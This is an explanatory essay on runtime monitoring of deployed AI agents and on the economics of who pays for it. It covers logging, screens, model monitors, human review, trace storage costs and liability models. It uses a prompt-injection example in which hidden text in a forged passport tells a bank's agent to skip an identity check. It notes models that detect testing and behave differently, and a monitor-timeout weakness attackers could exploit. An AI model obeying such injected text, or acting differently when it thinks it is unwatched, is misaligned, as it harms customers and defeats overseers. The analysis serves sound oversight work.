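# Runtime monitoring of AI deployed at economic scale and who pays for it

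## What runtime monitoring is and who can do it

Runtime monitoring means recording and checking what an AI system does while people are using it. The system may be a chatbot or an agent, which is an AI model connected to tools that let it search a database, send an email or move money with little human help. A company that monitors one keeps logs, runs automatic checks on them and has staff review what the checks flag.

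In the software industry, observability means collecting and querying records of how a system behaves, mostly to fix faults and track costs. Harm monitoring has the narrower aim of catching misuse and damaging or unauthorised actions. A firm can be very good at observability and poor at harm monitoring, and much of the argument about who pays depends on that difference.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring as any measurement of a system after it goes into at least partial operation. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, it distinguishes six kinds: monitoring of function, of infrastructure, of how people interact with the system, of attacks and misuse, of legal compliance, and of large-scale effects on society. The first two are ordinary observability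 work, while monitoring for harm falls mainly under misuse and compliance.

### Why testing before release does not replace it

Developers, the companies that train models and usually sell access to them, now routinely test their models before release. Rao and colleagues explain that these tests are incomplete because a model may respond differently to the same input on two occasions, and a controlled test leaves out most of what real users will do. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

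Testing before deployment can miss rare failures that become likely at scale. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 runs, where a run is one task from start to finish. A test of 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance of showing the failure at least once. A business that then uses the agent for a million runs should expect ten cases.

Engineers can prevent some damage by confining agents to a sealed environment (a sandbox) or limiting their powers, but these constraints can't fully replace monitoring. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that they work only for failures somebody predicted. Some dangerous powers are also essential to the agent's task. A bank can keep an agent that approves customers out of its payroll system, but it can't take away the agent's power to approve customers.

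OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a December 2026 DoNews item citing Bloomberg. The user count is probably somewhat high because, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out, one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. OpenAI said in July that it had over two million business customers, CTV News reported.

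Traffic is a better measure than user numbers of how much there is to monitor. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives a figure of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for Google's API, the connection through which other firms' software uses its models. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. A year earlier, Google (2025) reported 7 billion. It would take nearly 100 million people, reading without a break at an ordinary 250 words a minute, to keep up with this API, so machines have to do most of the checking.

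The tools agents use have changed too. Srikumar and Nguyen report that "action" tools, which directly edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% of these tools in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

### One bank, five layers

Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank whose agents take on new customers can show how monitoring works. The bank is the deployer, the firm that uses a model in its own business. An applicant uploads a passport photo. The agent reads it, queries an identity service, pulls a credit history, compares the results with the bank's rules, and either opens an account or passes the case to a clerk. Suppose the passport is forged and the image contains hidden text with an instruction to skip the identity check. Security specialists call this kind of attack prompt injection.

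Logging comes first because every other layer depends on it. The bank's software stores a trace of each run, which contains the prompts, model outputs, tool calls and their results. An investigator will also want the model version, system settings, alerts and recorded failures, according to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026). Without this information, the bank may know that it opened a bad account but be unable to find out why.

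An automated screen checks each input, output or action quickly and with little computing power. It may be a fixed rule ("never send a credit file outside the bank's network") or a classifier, a small program trained to sort text into harmless and suspicious. A probe is a classifier that needs especially little computing power because it reads internal signals the model has already computed while producing its answer. A screen might catch the hidden text in the passport image if the wording resembles attacks in its training data.

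A model monitor is a second AI model that reads the agent's trace and scores or blocks its actions. It can catch problems that are hard to express as a rule, such as an agent noting a mismatch between the passport photo and the identity record but approving the applicant anyway. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that reading the whole trace reveals many failures that hardly show in the agent's final output, such as faulty reasoning or a tool it should have used and didn't. The monitor might also misbehave, so some designs use a trusted monitor, a model that its operators think is unlikely to do so, often because it is older or weaker. Reading every trace with a large model is expensive, so many designs use a cascade, in which a cheap check covers all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive one.

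Anomaly detection compares many runs to find departures from the usual pattern. It might show that forty applications, each of which looks fine alone, share one phone number, or that the agent's approval rate jumped the day after a model update.

Observability and harm monitoring differ in what they count as an anomaly. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with a strict test for locating the step at fault. Let σ be the sequence of steps in a run, let *f*(σ) equal 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *g*(σ, *i*) be the same run with step *i* corrected. Step *i* is anomalous if *f*(σ) = 0 and *f*(*g*(σ, *i*)) = 1, meaning that the run failed and correcting that one step would have made it succeed. The survey considers this too narrow, partly because a run can finish smoothly with a wrong answer, and widens the term to anything before, during or after execution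 that interrupts a task or keeps it from being completed effectively. Even the wider definition is about the task. An agent that opens the right account for the right customer but also sends her credit history to a stranger has arguably completed its task, so observability could miss the disclosure that harm monitoring is meant to catch.

Human review is the last layer. Staff read the cases that the automatic layers flag and, ideally, a random sample of the rest, since otherwise nobody learns what those layers miss. The reviewer at the bank has to decide whether the agent's judgment was defensible or discriminatory, and as Srikumar and Nguyen stress, that takes knowledge of the field as well as skill at sorting alerts. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) describes two ways this layer can fail: alert fatigue, when reviewers see so many alerts that they stop attending to them, and oversight in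 name only, when a person signs off without really checking.

### Blocking an action and reviewing it afterwards

Any of these checks can run before or after an action takes effect. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) distinguishes between an *observation event*, where the software reports what the agent is doing and lets it continue, and a *decision event*, where the software holds the operation until the monitors have returned an answer. A notice that arrives before a tool call is still only an observation event if nothing holds the call back.

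Much monitoring reviews what an agent has already done. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) calls observability tools "inherently retrospective" because they collect data for later inspection and do not change what the agent does during the run. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents also worked after the fact when SecurityBrief New Zealand described it in March 2026, though a faster version could eventually check actions before they happen. People also tend to check afterwards. The software developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their coding agents live. They gave the agents small tasks and relied mostly on reviewing the results.

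The bank's choice depends on what it can undo. It can freeze a wrongly opened account the next morning, so review may be enough. It can't recall a credit file sent to a stranger, so only blocking helps there. But with blocking, every check adds delay and every false alarm holds up a legitimate customer. The bank also has to decide what happens when a monitor times out or returns no clear answer. If the action goes ahead, an attacker has a reason to make the monitor time out. If it doesn't, a slow monitor can halt the whole service.

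### Counting a monitor's errors

Four numbers describe how well a monitor works. As an invented example, suppose the bank's agents take 100,000 actions in a month, 100 of them harmful, and every action passes through one monitor.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

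The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions the monitor lets through, here 10 in 100, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags, here 999 in 99,900, or 1%.

Even with those low error rates, only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are real, about one in twelve. The base rate of harm is so low that the 1% of harmless actions flagged by mistake far outnumber the harmful actions caught. If harm were ten times rarer, only about one in 112 of the same monitor's alerts would be real, which would make reviewing them more tedious.

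Coverage is the share of all runs that reach the monitor. If 40% of the bank's runs go through a system that isn't connected to the monitor, coverage is 60%, and if harm is spread evenly, the monitor catches 54 harmful actions instead of 90. Its measured miss rate will still be 10%, because that rate excludes runs that never reached it. Harm may well be spread unevenly, though. Rao and colleagues describe one gap in coverage where staff who have approved AI tools at work still use personal accounts for some queries, and there is little reason to think those queries are the safest ones.

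### Who holds which records

Suppose the forged passport gets through and a fraudster has an account. The evidence now lies in several places.

The developer can see the text that goes into and comes out of its model, as far as its contract with the bank lets it keep or read that text. It can also run probes, which need access to the model's internals. It can't see whether the customer turned out to be a fraud. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work for the point that a developer doesn't know how people are using its model unless the deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from a customer, and passes the information on.

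The cloud host, whose data centres run the bank's software, has records of machines, network traffic and log-ins. If the bank rents the model through the host, the host may also store the prompts where the developer can't access them.

The bank has the customer's file, the calls to its own databases and, months later, the record of the unpaid overdraft. It normally can't see inside a commercial model, and it doesn't know that somebody tried the same passport at four other banks. A seller of monitoring software might know this if those banks are also its clients, but it receives only the traces that clients choose to send, and its contracts may forbid combining different clients' traces. A public authority such as a banking supervisor generally sees what firms report and what it demands after something has gone wrong.

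Often nobody has the whole record. According to one of the works that Rao and colleagues draw on, developers, hosts and providers "have only partial information". Some of the reasons are technical, such as logs scattered over many machines. Others are legal, since activity logs may contain personal data that a firm cannot share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers can also block sharing. Srikumar and Nguyen want a common format for traces that would record which model ran, which tools it used and what data it touched, with privacy rules built in from the start. This would make records easier to combine, but it would not give anyone a reason to share them.

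### Two views of who will pay

On the funding view, commercial use provides both the money and the motive for good monitoring. A bank whose agent opens accounts for fraudsters loses its own money, so it has a reason to watch the agent. It already collects traces to find faults, and harm monitoring can use the same traces. Building a good monitor is largely a one-off expense, which a developer with a billion users can spread across all of them. Engineering can also reduce the running cost. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used a cascade to cut the computing overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%. Big customers in regulated trades can refuse to buy an agent they cannot audit. Sellers have responded, and Rao and colleagues describe a fast-growing market in monitoring tools.

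On the cost-cutting view, competition drives firms to spend less on monitoring than safety requires. Monitoring adds expense and delay to every run, but firms can't bill for the incidents it prevents. Much of the damage is also external harm, meaning that it falls on people other than the firm that ran the agent, such as an applicant whose credit history the agent leaks. Buyers can't easily tell a careful monitor from a token one, so a seller who skimps on monitoring can undercut one who doesn't. One participant in the NIST workshops remarked that without customer buy-in there is no incentive to pay for monitoring as an extra feature, and Srikumar and Nguyen assert that engineering budgets, rather than risk, currently determine what firms monitor. Neither statement comes with spending data, so they are better treated as informed testimony than as proof.

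Evidence would support the funding view if spending on harm monitoring kept pace with use where no law required it, if coverage and miss rates held steady as traffic grew, and if firms usually caught harm to outsiders before the outsiders did. It would support the cost-cutting view if coverage shrank as traffic grew, if firms thinned out monitors or switched them off when prices fell, and if incidents came to light through victims, journalists or independent researchers. A bank with excellent monitors for fraud against itself, but none for applicants its agent wrongly turns away, would fit the cost-cutting view however large its monitoring budget. Rising sales of observability software would fit either view, because under both, firms will pay to find faults that cost them money.

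## How the cost of monitoring adds up

A firm that monitors its agents pays to store their traces, run software over them and have people look into what the software flags. On most assumptions, storage is by far the smallest of these three costs, though it attracts many of the complaints.

### What a trace contains

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity, provides the closest thing to a common format for traces. A trace in this format is a tree of *spans*. Each span covers one piece of work, such as a call to a model, and holds its start time, end time and a list of labelled facts.

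When the bank's agent handles the forged passport, one span covers the whole run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives that span fields for the agent's name and version, a conversation identifier and token counts. Each model call and each tool use has its own span beneath it. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a model-call span can hold the model requested, the model that answered, the input and output token counts, the reason the model stopped and any error. A tool span holds the tool's name and an identifier for the call. The bank's spans might be, in order, a model call, the identity service, a second model call, the credit bureau, a third model call and the account opening.

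So far the trace contains none of the text that passed between the agent, the model and the tools. The fields for this text are optional, and OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, messages and outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive. For live systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, it recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access rules and putting only a reference in the span. A bank that keeps the default settings will know that its agent called the identity service, how long the call took and whether it failed. That is reasonable for observability, but the records won't include the hidden instruction from the passport image, and a model monitor checking them for harm would have almost nothing to read.

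The format is also unfinished. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved its AI fields into their own repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them by 21 August. For *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026), Kovrr, an AI governance company, gave five commercial coding agents the same task and captured what they reported. The share of each agent's labels that followed the standard AI names ranged from 5% to 100%. A search for a standard label silently returns nothing from an agent that uses a different one. Kovrr also found no standard field for a human's approval of an action, though four of the five agents recorded approvals under their own labels.

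Support for exporting agent traces is spreading. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public test of trace export in October. But OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) still describes connecting each new agent framework as substantial engineering work, and the project is now trying to have agents do it.

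Even a complete trace records only what the agent attempted, which may differ from what happened. Kovrr points out that a span can show a command and its output without showing whether the command changed anything in the target system. To find out, the bank has to match the trace against its database's own log. The agent's software also writes the trace, so if somebody switches the reporting off, the missing records look like inactivity.

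### Storing each message once

A model remembers nothing from one call to the next, so the agent's software typically sends it the whole conversation again at every step. Software that saves the input of every call therefore saves the opening instructions at step one, again at step two, and so on. If a run has *k* steps and each adds one message, the store ends up with

1 + 2 + 3 + … + *k* = *k*(*k* + 1)/2

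messages, of which only *k* are different. A ten-step run takes 55 stored messages to preserve ten. A 50-step run takes 1,275 to preserve 50.

*How Laminar compresses agent traces by 20x* (Robert, 2026) explains how one vendor avoids the waste. Its software computes a hash of each message (a 32-byte code that is effectively unique to that message), stores the message once per trace and keeps only a list of hashes in each span. The database rebuilds the full input when somebody opens the trace.

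Robert's figures for the saving are not quite consistent. He gives 20-fold as the average across customers, 5- to 10-fold for realistic long runs and nearly 50-fold for a 50-step coding agent. If every step adds the same amount of text, the saving over *k* steps is (*k* + 1)/2, or about 25-fold for 50 steps. It approaches 50-fold only when most of the text is present from the start, as with very long fixed instructions. Unlike most ways to shrink a log, the method loses no information.

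tianpan.co's *Token-Aware Logging* (2026), a post on a practitioner's blog, recommends a more drastic saving. Instead of the prompt, the firm stores a hash of it, the version of the template behind it and the values that the software filled in. An engineer can usually rebuild the prompt from these, provided the values are short. A passport scan with text hidden in it isn't short, and if the bank discards it to save space, it discards the evidence of the attack.

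### Sampling, retention and privacy

Firms also save money by keeping records of only some runs. In head sampling, the software decides at the start of a run whether to keep its record, usually at a fixed rate. In tail sampling, it decides after the run ends, when the outcome is known. The website tianpan.co recommends keeping every run that hit an error, triggered a safety filter, cost far more than usual or got a poor score, plus 5–10% of the rest.

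Tail sampling is good for finding faults, but it keeps the runs that some check has already flagged and discards most of the others, which can include harmful runs that finished smoothly. If a victim complains two months later, the trace is probably gone.

Kovrr traces the habit of sampling to Dapper, a Google system described in 2010 that kept one trace in 1,024. That was enough to find a slow server, because the slowness recurs and a later sample will catch it. But if a firm runs agents a million times a day and ten of those runs are harmful, the same sampling rate would preserve one harmful run about every hundred days. Srikumar and Nguyen offer network security as a model because that industry logs perhaps one packet in a thousand. The comparison seems weak for agents, because a single unauthorised transfer may be the whole incident.

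Retention raises the same difficulty. The scheme on tianpan.co keeps full records for 7 to 30 days, then keeps only summary fields and counts for 90 days or more. The bank might not discover the fraudulent account until an overdraft goes unpaid months later. Six months is a more useful period for harm monitoring, and Kovrr notes that the EU's AI Act also requires deployers to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least that long. The records needed to check a trace must be kept as long as the trace itself. If the bank keeps its database log for only 90 days, it can check only 90 days of traces.

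A firm that keeps everything for six months keeps passports, credit histories and whatever else customers typed. It can remove sensitive content before traces leave its systems, as in Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026), but this may also remove evidence. Separate storage with strict access rules preserves more of the evidence. With either method, the settings are worth testing. According to one vendor's documentation, its coding agent would block data exports over an unencrypted connection, but when Kovrr tested it, the agent exported 407 KB, including prompts, without a warning.

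### Raw storage and searchable storage

Cloud companies sell two different products for storing logs. One is object storage, which holds files cheaply but does little else. Toor, of the storage company Cloudian, lists Amazon's standard rate in the eastern US as $0.023 per gigabyte per month for the first 50 terabytes and $0.022 for the next 450.

Searchable storage processes each record as it arrives, so that an investigator can find, say, every run that mentioned a particular phone number. AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch*, the page for Amazon's logging service, lists collection, storage and searches as separate items. SigNoz's *CloudWatch Pricing Without the Confusion [Part 1]* puts the prices at $0.50 per gigabyte to collect, $0.03 per gigabyte per month to store and $0.005 per gigabyte scanned in each search. Searchable storage is expensive because of collection. Storing a gigabyte costs about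 the same as in object storage, but collecting it costs as much as keeping it in object storage for nearly 22 months.

Firms can keep everything in object storage and load a portion into the searchable tool when they need it, as Mezmo's *Enhancing Datadog Observability with Telemetry Pipelines* recommends. This works well for investigating a known incident, but less well for anomaly detection, which has to search recent runs constantly.

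### The cost of one run

The running cost of monitoring an average run is:

**cost per run = storage + screen + (share escalated × model reading) + (share flagged × human review)**

*Storage* is the cost of keeping one trace for the whole retention period. *Screen* is the cost of the cheap automatic check on every run. The *share escalated* is the fraction of runs that the screen passes to a model monitor, and *model reading* is the monitor's cost per trace. The *share flagged* is the fraction of all runs that go to a person for review, and *human review* is the cost per case. The formula leaves out the fixed cost of building the system.

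Suppose a firm's agents complete a million runs a day at $1 each, and each run produces 100,000 tokens of new text. At about four bytes a token, each run produces 0.4 MB. tianpan.co estimates that an agent produces 10 to 50 KB of text per turn, so 0.4 MB is equivalent to 8 to 40 turns. That size could be too low for some agents, since OpenAI's Codex produced 2.7 MB on a four-step task in Kovrr's test.

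**Storage.** At 0.4 MB per trace, a million runs a day produce 400 GB daily, or about 73 TB in six months. Raw storage for six months of traces costs roughly $1,700 a month, or $55 a day, at $0.023 per gigabyte per month. If the typical trace were 2.7 MB, like Codex's, it would cost about $11,000 a month. Searchable storage for the 0.4 MB traces would cost about $8,000 a month, plus $365 for each search through the full six months.

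Screening with a probe would cost next to nothing, while a small model that reads everything costs more. In *The Tokenomics of Trust*, written for the monitoring vendor Splunk, Lacey claims that small models built for scoring are about 97% cheaper than the large models firms usually use as judges. Assuming a large model costs $1 per million tokens, the small one would cost $3,000 a day to read 100 billion tokens.

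**Model reading.** A large model that reads every trace processes 100 billion tokens a day, which costs $100,000 at the same assumed price. If the screen escalates only 5% of runs, the cost of model reading falls to $5,000 a day.

**Human review.** If 0.4% of harmless runs still reach a reviewer after both automatic checks, reviewers get 4,000 cases a day. At ten minutes each, these cases take about 670 hours, which requires roughly 95 reviewers each doing seven hours of review a day. At an assumed $60 an hour, the firm pays about $40,000 a day.

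Suppose that ten of the million runs are harmful and that the two checks together miss 17% of them, for example because the screen misses 10% and the model monitor misses about 8% of the rest. Reviewers would receive some 4,008 cases a day, of which about 8 would be real, or one in roughly 480. A reviewer who handles 42 cases a day would see a real one about every eleven or twelve working days, and would probably be paying less attention by then.

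| Cost per day | Screen, then model reads 5% | Same, with 0.05% false alarms | Model reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw storage | $55 | $55 | $55 |
| Screen | $3,000 | $3,000 | none |
| Model reading | $5,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Human review | $40,000 | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | about $48,000 | about $13,000 | about $140,000 |
| Share of the agents' running cost | 4.8% | 1.3% | 14% |

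The right-hand column assumes, generously to the cascade, that reading everything catches no more harm and raises no fewer false alarms.

Calculations like these show which cost is largest, but not what firms do. Human review is the largest cost in the left-hand column mainly because one review costs $10 and one model reading costs 10 cents, and that ratio is the least certain part of the example. Lacey reports that a large-model judge costs nearly as much to run as the work it judges, and that firms therefore often check 10% of their traffic or less. If the judge cost that much here, reading every trace would cost close to $1 million a day, and reading even 5% would cost about $50,000, more than the human reviewers. Lacey has a commercial interest in selling small models, but the claim is plausible for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. The estimate is probably too high for a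 long agent run, because the agent rereads its history at every step, while the monitor can read the finished trace once.

Whether the total is worth spending also depends on how much harm the monitoring prevents. In the left-hand column, the firm spends about $5,800 for each harmful run it catches. If a harmful run costs the firm $2,000 and a customer $20,000, monitoring saves money for the two of them combined but loses money for the firm.

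### Fewer false alarms

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 0.05% reduces the daily caseload from 4,008 to about 508. Twelve reviewers could handle that for about $5,000 a day, and one case in 61 would be real. The firm catches the same number of harmful runs as before, at a cost of about $1,600 each.

One human review costs as much as a hundred model readings, so a firm can save money by adding machine checks that reduce the number of human reviews. A second model reading of all 4,008 flagged runs would cost about $400 a day. If it correctly dismissed seven in eight of the false alarms, it would save $35,000 a day in human review. But it might also dismiss some of the eight real cases. Cost calculations can't determine how many it would miss, but controlled tests have measured both how much money cascades save and what they miss.

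### Monitoring some deployments more heavily

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that firms should set the level of monitoring by risk. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. They compare setting the level by budget to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors.

The saving can be large. Suppose 100,000 of the million runs come from high-risk deployments and contain nine of the ten harmful runs. The firm has a model read all 100,000, at a cost of $10,000 a day, and the model still flags 0.4% of harmless runs and misses 17% of harmful ones. The other 900,000 runs go through the screen alone, which the firm sets to flag only glaring cases. If the screen flags 0.01% of harmless runs and misses 70% of harmful ones, reviewers get about 500 cases a day, and the whole system costs about $18,000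 a day instead of $48,000. It catches an average of 7.8 harmful runs a day, down from 8.3.

The number of harmful runs caught depends on whether the firm has sorted its deployments correctly. If nine of the ten harmful runs are actually in the low-risk group, the same system catches only 3.5 of the ten, and the firm might not discover the mistake for some time. It could have the model read a random 1% of low-risk runs for another $900 a day, plus the cost of reviewing what it flags, but that sample would include one of the nine daily harmful runs only about once every eleven days.

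How a firm sorts its agents by risk also depends on whose risk it considers. A bank could easily put an agent that answers complaints in its low-risk group, even if the agent sometimes talks customers out of refunds they are owed.

### Checks that must finish before the action

These calculations assume that the monitor checks each run after it finishes. If the monitor has to approve each action in advance, it must reread the whole trace so far at every step to judge the action in context. With 20 steps of 5,000 tokens each, it reads 5,000 + 10,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or 1.05 million in all. At the assumed price that costs $1.05, slightly more than the run itself. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, and a cascade would cut the bill further, but monitoring each run this way still costs much more than reading the trace once.

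Monitoring also slows the system down. If each check takes two seconds, 20 of them add 40 seconds to the run. Lacey says that small scoring models are fast enough to block outputs as they happen, but people aren't. If reviewers check outputs afterwards, they can work through the queue the next morning. If customers have to wait for the review, the firm needs an average of 28 reviewers busy at every hour of the day and night, plus spare ones for the peaks. Each of the 4,000 false alarms then also delays a legitimate customer by at least ten minutes. If one in twenty of these customers gives up, and each was worth $100 to the firm, it loses another $20,000 a day.

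Holding only irreversible actions is far cheaper. If 2% of runs include one, a full model reading before each such action would cost about $2,000 a day. At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, only 80 harmless runs a day would have to wait for human review.

### Is full logging impractical?

Srikumar and Nguyen write that if a bank logs every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents, the cost of "retaining and processing" the logs becomes impractical. But retention alone is affordable. Raw storage costs $55 a day for agents that cost $1 million a day to run. Keeping only a random tenth of the traces would save about $50 a day and lose 90% of the evidence.

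Even a wasteful system would be affordable at this scale. If the firm put everything into searchable storage and saved the whole conversation again at each of 50 steps, each trace would grow from 0.4 MB to about 10 MB. Collecting these traces and keeping six months of them would cost around $7,000 a day, or 0.7% of what the agents cost.

The claim is stronger for cheap agents, and stronger still if "processing" includes having a model read the traces. If the same runs cost five cents each instead of a dollar, the wasteful system would add 14% to the bill, and having a model read every trace would cost twice as much as the runs. tianpan.co describes a team whose logging and evaluation cost three times as much as the model calls they covered. Its agents cost a few cents a run, its software stored full prompts on every span and duplicated tool outputs, and a model judged every captured trace,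 which is not a storage cost. *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, says that records from coding agents are expensive to store and, worse, impossible to make sense of, though the second complaint holds up better than the first.

Small deployers pay more per run because they spread the fixed costs over fewer runs. An engineer who earns $200,000 a year and only maintains the logging adds about $550 a day. That is a twentieth of a cent per run for a firm with a million runs a day, but 55 cents per run for a firm with a thousand, which may well be a good reason not to build a full log. If a firm with a million runs a day keeps no text from them, the reason is more likely to be privacy or a default setting that nobody changed than the price of storage.

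## When economic theory expects firms to fund or cut monitoring

A firm gains by spending more on monitoring as long as each extra dollar saves it more than a dollar in losses. Economists have a standard model of this choice, which they developed for accidents in general. The model can't settle whether the funding view or the cost-cutting view is right, but it helps identify the facts that would.

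### One firm's choice

Let *m* be a firm's yearly spending on harm monitoring, *p*(*m*) the chance of a serious incident in a year, and *D* the loss from an incident that the firm itself bears. The firm chooses *m* to minimise

*m* + *p*(*m*)*D*.

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) starts from the same sum, with "care" in place of monitoring. Suppose the annual chance of an incident is *p*(*m*) = 0.1·exp(−*m*/*s*), where *m* is spending on monitoring and *s* = $1m. A firm that spends nothing then has a 10% chance of an incident each year, and each additional $1m removes about 63% of the remaining chance. The first million cuts the chance by 6.3 percentage points and the second by 2.3.

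The firm stops adding monitoring when another dollar spent would save only one dollar of expected loss. That happens at *m* = *s*·ln(0.1*D*/*s*), where the remaining chance of an incident is *s*/*D*. If an incident would cost the firm $50m, it spends about $1.6m and leaves a 2% chance. If the same incident does $500m of damage in total, the right amount to spend is about $3.9m, which leaves a 0.2% chance.

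The $2.3m spending gap exists because the firm doesn't count the other $450m of damage, which falls on others. Closing the gap would cut expected damage from $10m to $1m a year, but most of the benefit would go to people outside the firm.

| Loss the firm counts | Yearly spending | Chance of an incident | Expected total damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m or less | nothing | 10% | $50m |
| $20m | $0.7m | 5% | $25m |
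| $50m | $1.6m | 2% | $10m |
| $275m | $3.3m | 0.36% | $1.8m |
| $500m | $3.9m | 0.2% | $1m |

This model includes no rival firms. A monopolist would leave the same gap, so weakening competition would not be enough to close it. The gap may also be common, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of sexual images made without their consent.

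The numbers are invented, and the curve overstates what monitoring can achieve because it assumes that enough spending can bring the chance of harm as close to zero as the firm likes. If 40% of runs never reach the monitor and harm is spread evenly across runs, even a perfect monitor can't bring the chance below 4%. The firm would do better to connect the missing runs than to spend more on improving the monitor.

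The model also implies that growth makes each run safer only to the extent that monitoring is a fixed cost. Suppose the firm's agents do ten times as much work, which raises expected incidents without monitoring from 0.1 to 1 a year. If the monitor costs the same whatever the traffic, the firm raises its spending from $1.6m to $3.9m, and expected incidents stay at 0.02 a year. If the cost of monitoring grows in line with traffic, so that *s* rises to $10m, the firm spends ten times as much as before and still expects ten times as many incidents. Engineering is mostly a fixed cost, but human review, often the largest item, mostly grows with traffic.

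### What narrows the gap

Monitoring can pay for itself if it is good enough that a clerk no longer has to approve every step, because the agents then get more done and the firm saves wages. Suppose each dollar of monitoring saves 50 cents this way. The firm then raises its monitoring spending to $2.3m, the chance of an incident falls to 1%, and expected damage halves to $5m. The right amount of spending also rises, to $4.6m, because monitoring has become cheaper for everyone. Firms still underspend by $2.3m, but the underspending does half as much damage.

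This is probably the best argument for the funding view, and researchers can use company accounts and surveys to test how often it holds. Its weakness is that the firm saves the wages whether or not the monitor catches much. A token monitor that gives managers an excuse to remove the clerk would raise output as much as a good one, even though the clerk was also a safeguard.

Liability makes the firm count harm to others. If the bank in the example had to pay for half of the $450m, it would count $275m and spend $3.3m, which would close almost three quarters of the gap. Because of diminishing returns, a court that makes firms pay for only half of the harm they cause might still get most of the benefit.

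Reputation works the same way when buyers learn of an incident and leave. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), this requires buyers to have accurate information about a product's safety, prefer safer products and act on that preference. An applicant whom a bank's agent wrongly turns away may never learn that an agent made the decision, let alone that it made a mistake. Monitoring could even hurt the firm in such cases. If nobody else would discover the error, a firm that reviews its traces creates the only evidence against itself, so not reviewing them may be the cheapest policy.

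Firms can also share the cost of monitoring. Suppose 100 small banks use the same agent, and each has a 10% yearly chance of an incident that would cost it $5m. None of them would buy its own monitoring, because the first dollar spent would reduce its expected losses by only 50 cents. Together, they lose an average of $50m a year. If the developer can build one monitor that protects them all, the banks do best by jointly spending $3.9m, or $39,000 each, which cuts their combined average losses to $1m a year.

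Whether the developer would build the monitoring depends on what it can charge. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells one AI model to several competing firms and bargains with each over the fee. The developer's spending on safety benefits all of them, so the return grows with the number of customers. But the developer collects only part of this benefit in fees, so it may spend too little even though its customers would jointly be willing to pay for more. In the example of the 100 banks, a developer that collected 40% of the benefit would spend $3m and leave losses of $2.5m, which is still far better than if each bank spent nothing.

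A badly placed rule could disturb this arrangement. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a safety standard that applies only to deployers can make products less safe. Suppose revenue is four times the final level of safety, the developer and the deployer split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds one unit, the final level is 2, and the developer earns 3. If a regulator requires the deployer to reach 1.6, the developer can add nothing and leave the deployer to supply all the safety. The developer then earns 3.2, and safety falls from 2 to 1.6. In their model, suitable standards for both firms prevent this. Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified cost function and the lack of competition among deployers in their model. The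 possibility of backfiring is a reason to check which firms bear a rule, but it gives little reason to expect rules to fail.

### What widens the gap

Buyers can't reward good monitoring if they can't recognise it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, illustrates this problem with used cars whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But only the owner knows how good the car is. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars with a quality below 1. These average 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, who therefore refuses to pay 1. The same happens at every other price, so nobody trades.

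The market for AI agents is unlikely to vanish like this, because buyers want agents for other reasons and sellers can choose how well to monitor them. A more likely result is that most sellers offer token monitoring. Buyers won't learn much from experience either, because a clean record is weak evidence of good monitoring. An agent with a 2% yearly chance of an incident has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, while an agent with a 0.2% yearly chance has a 98% chance. Sellers may not know the quality of what they sell, although Akerlof's model assumes they do. Askell and colleagues point out that a company overconfident in its own system will also spend too little on safety.

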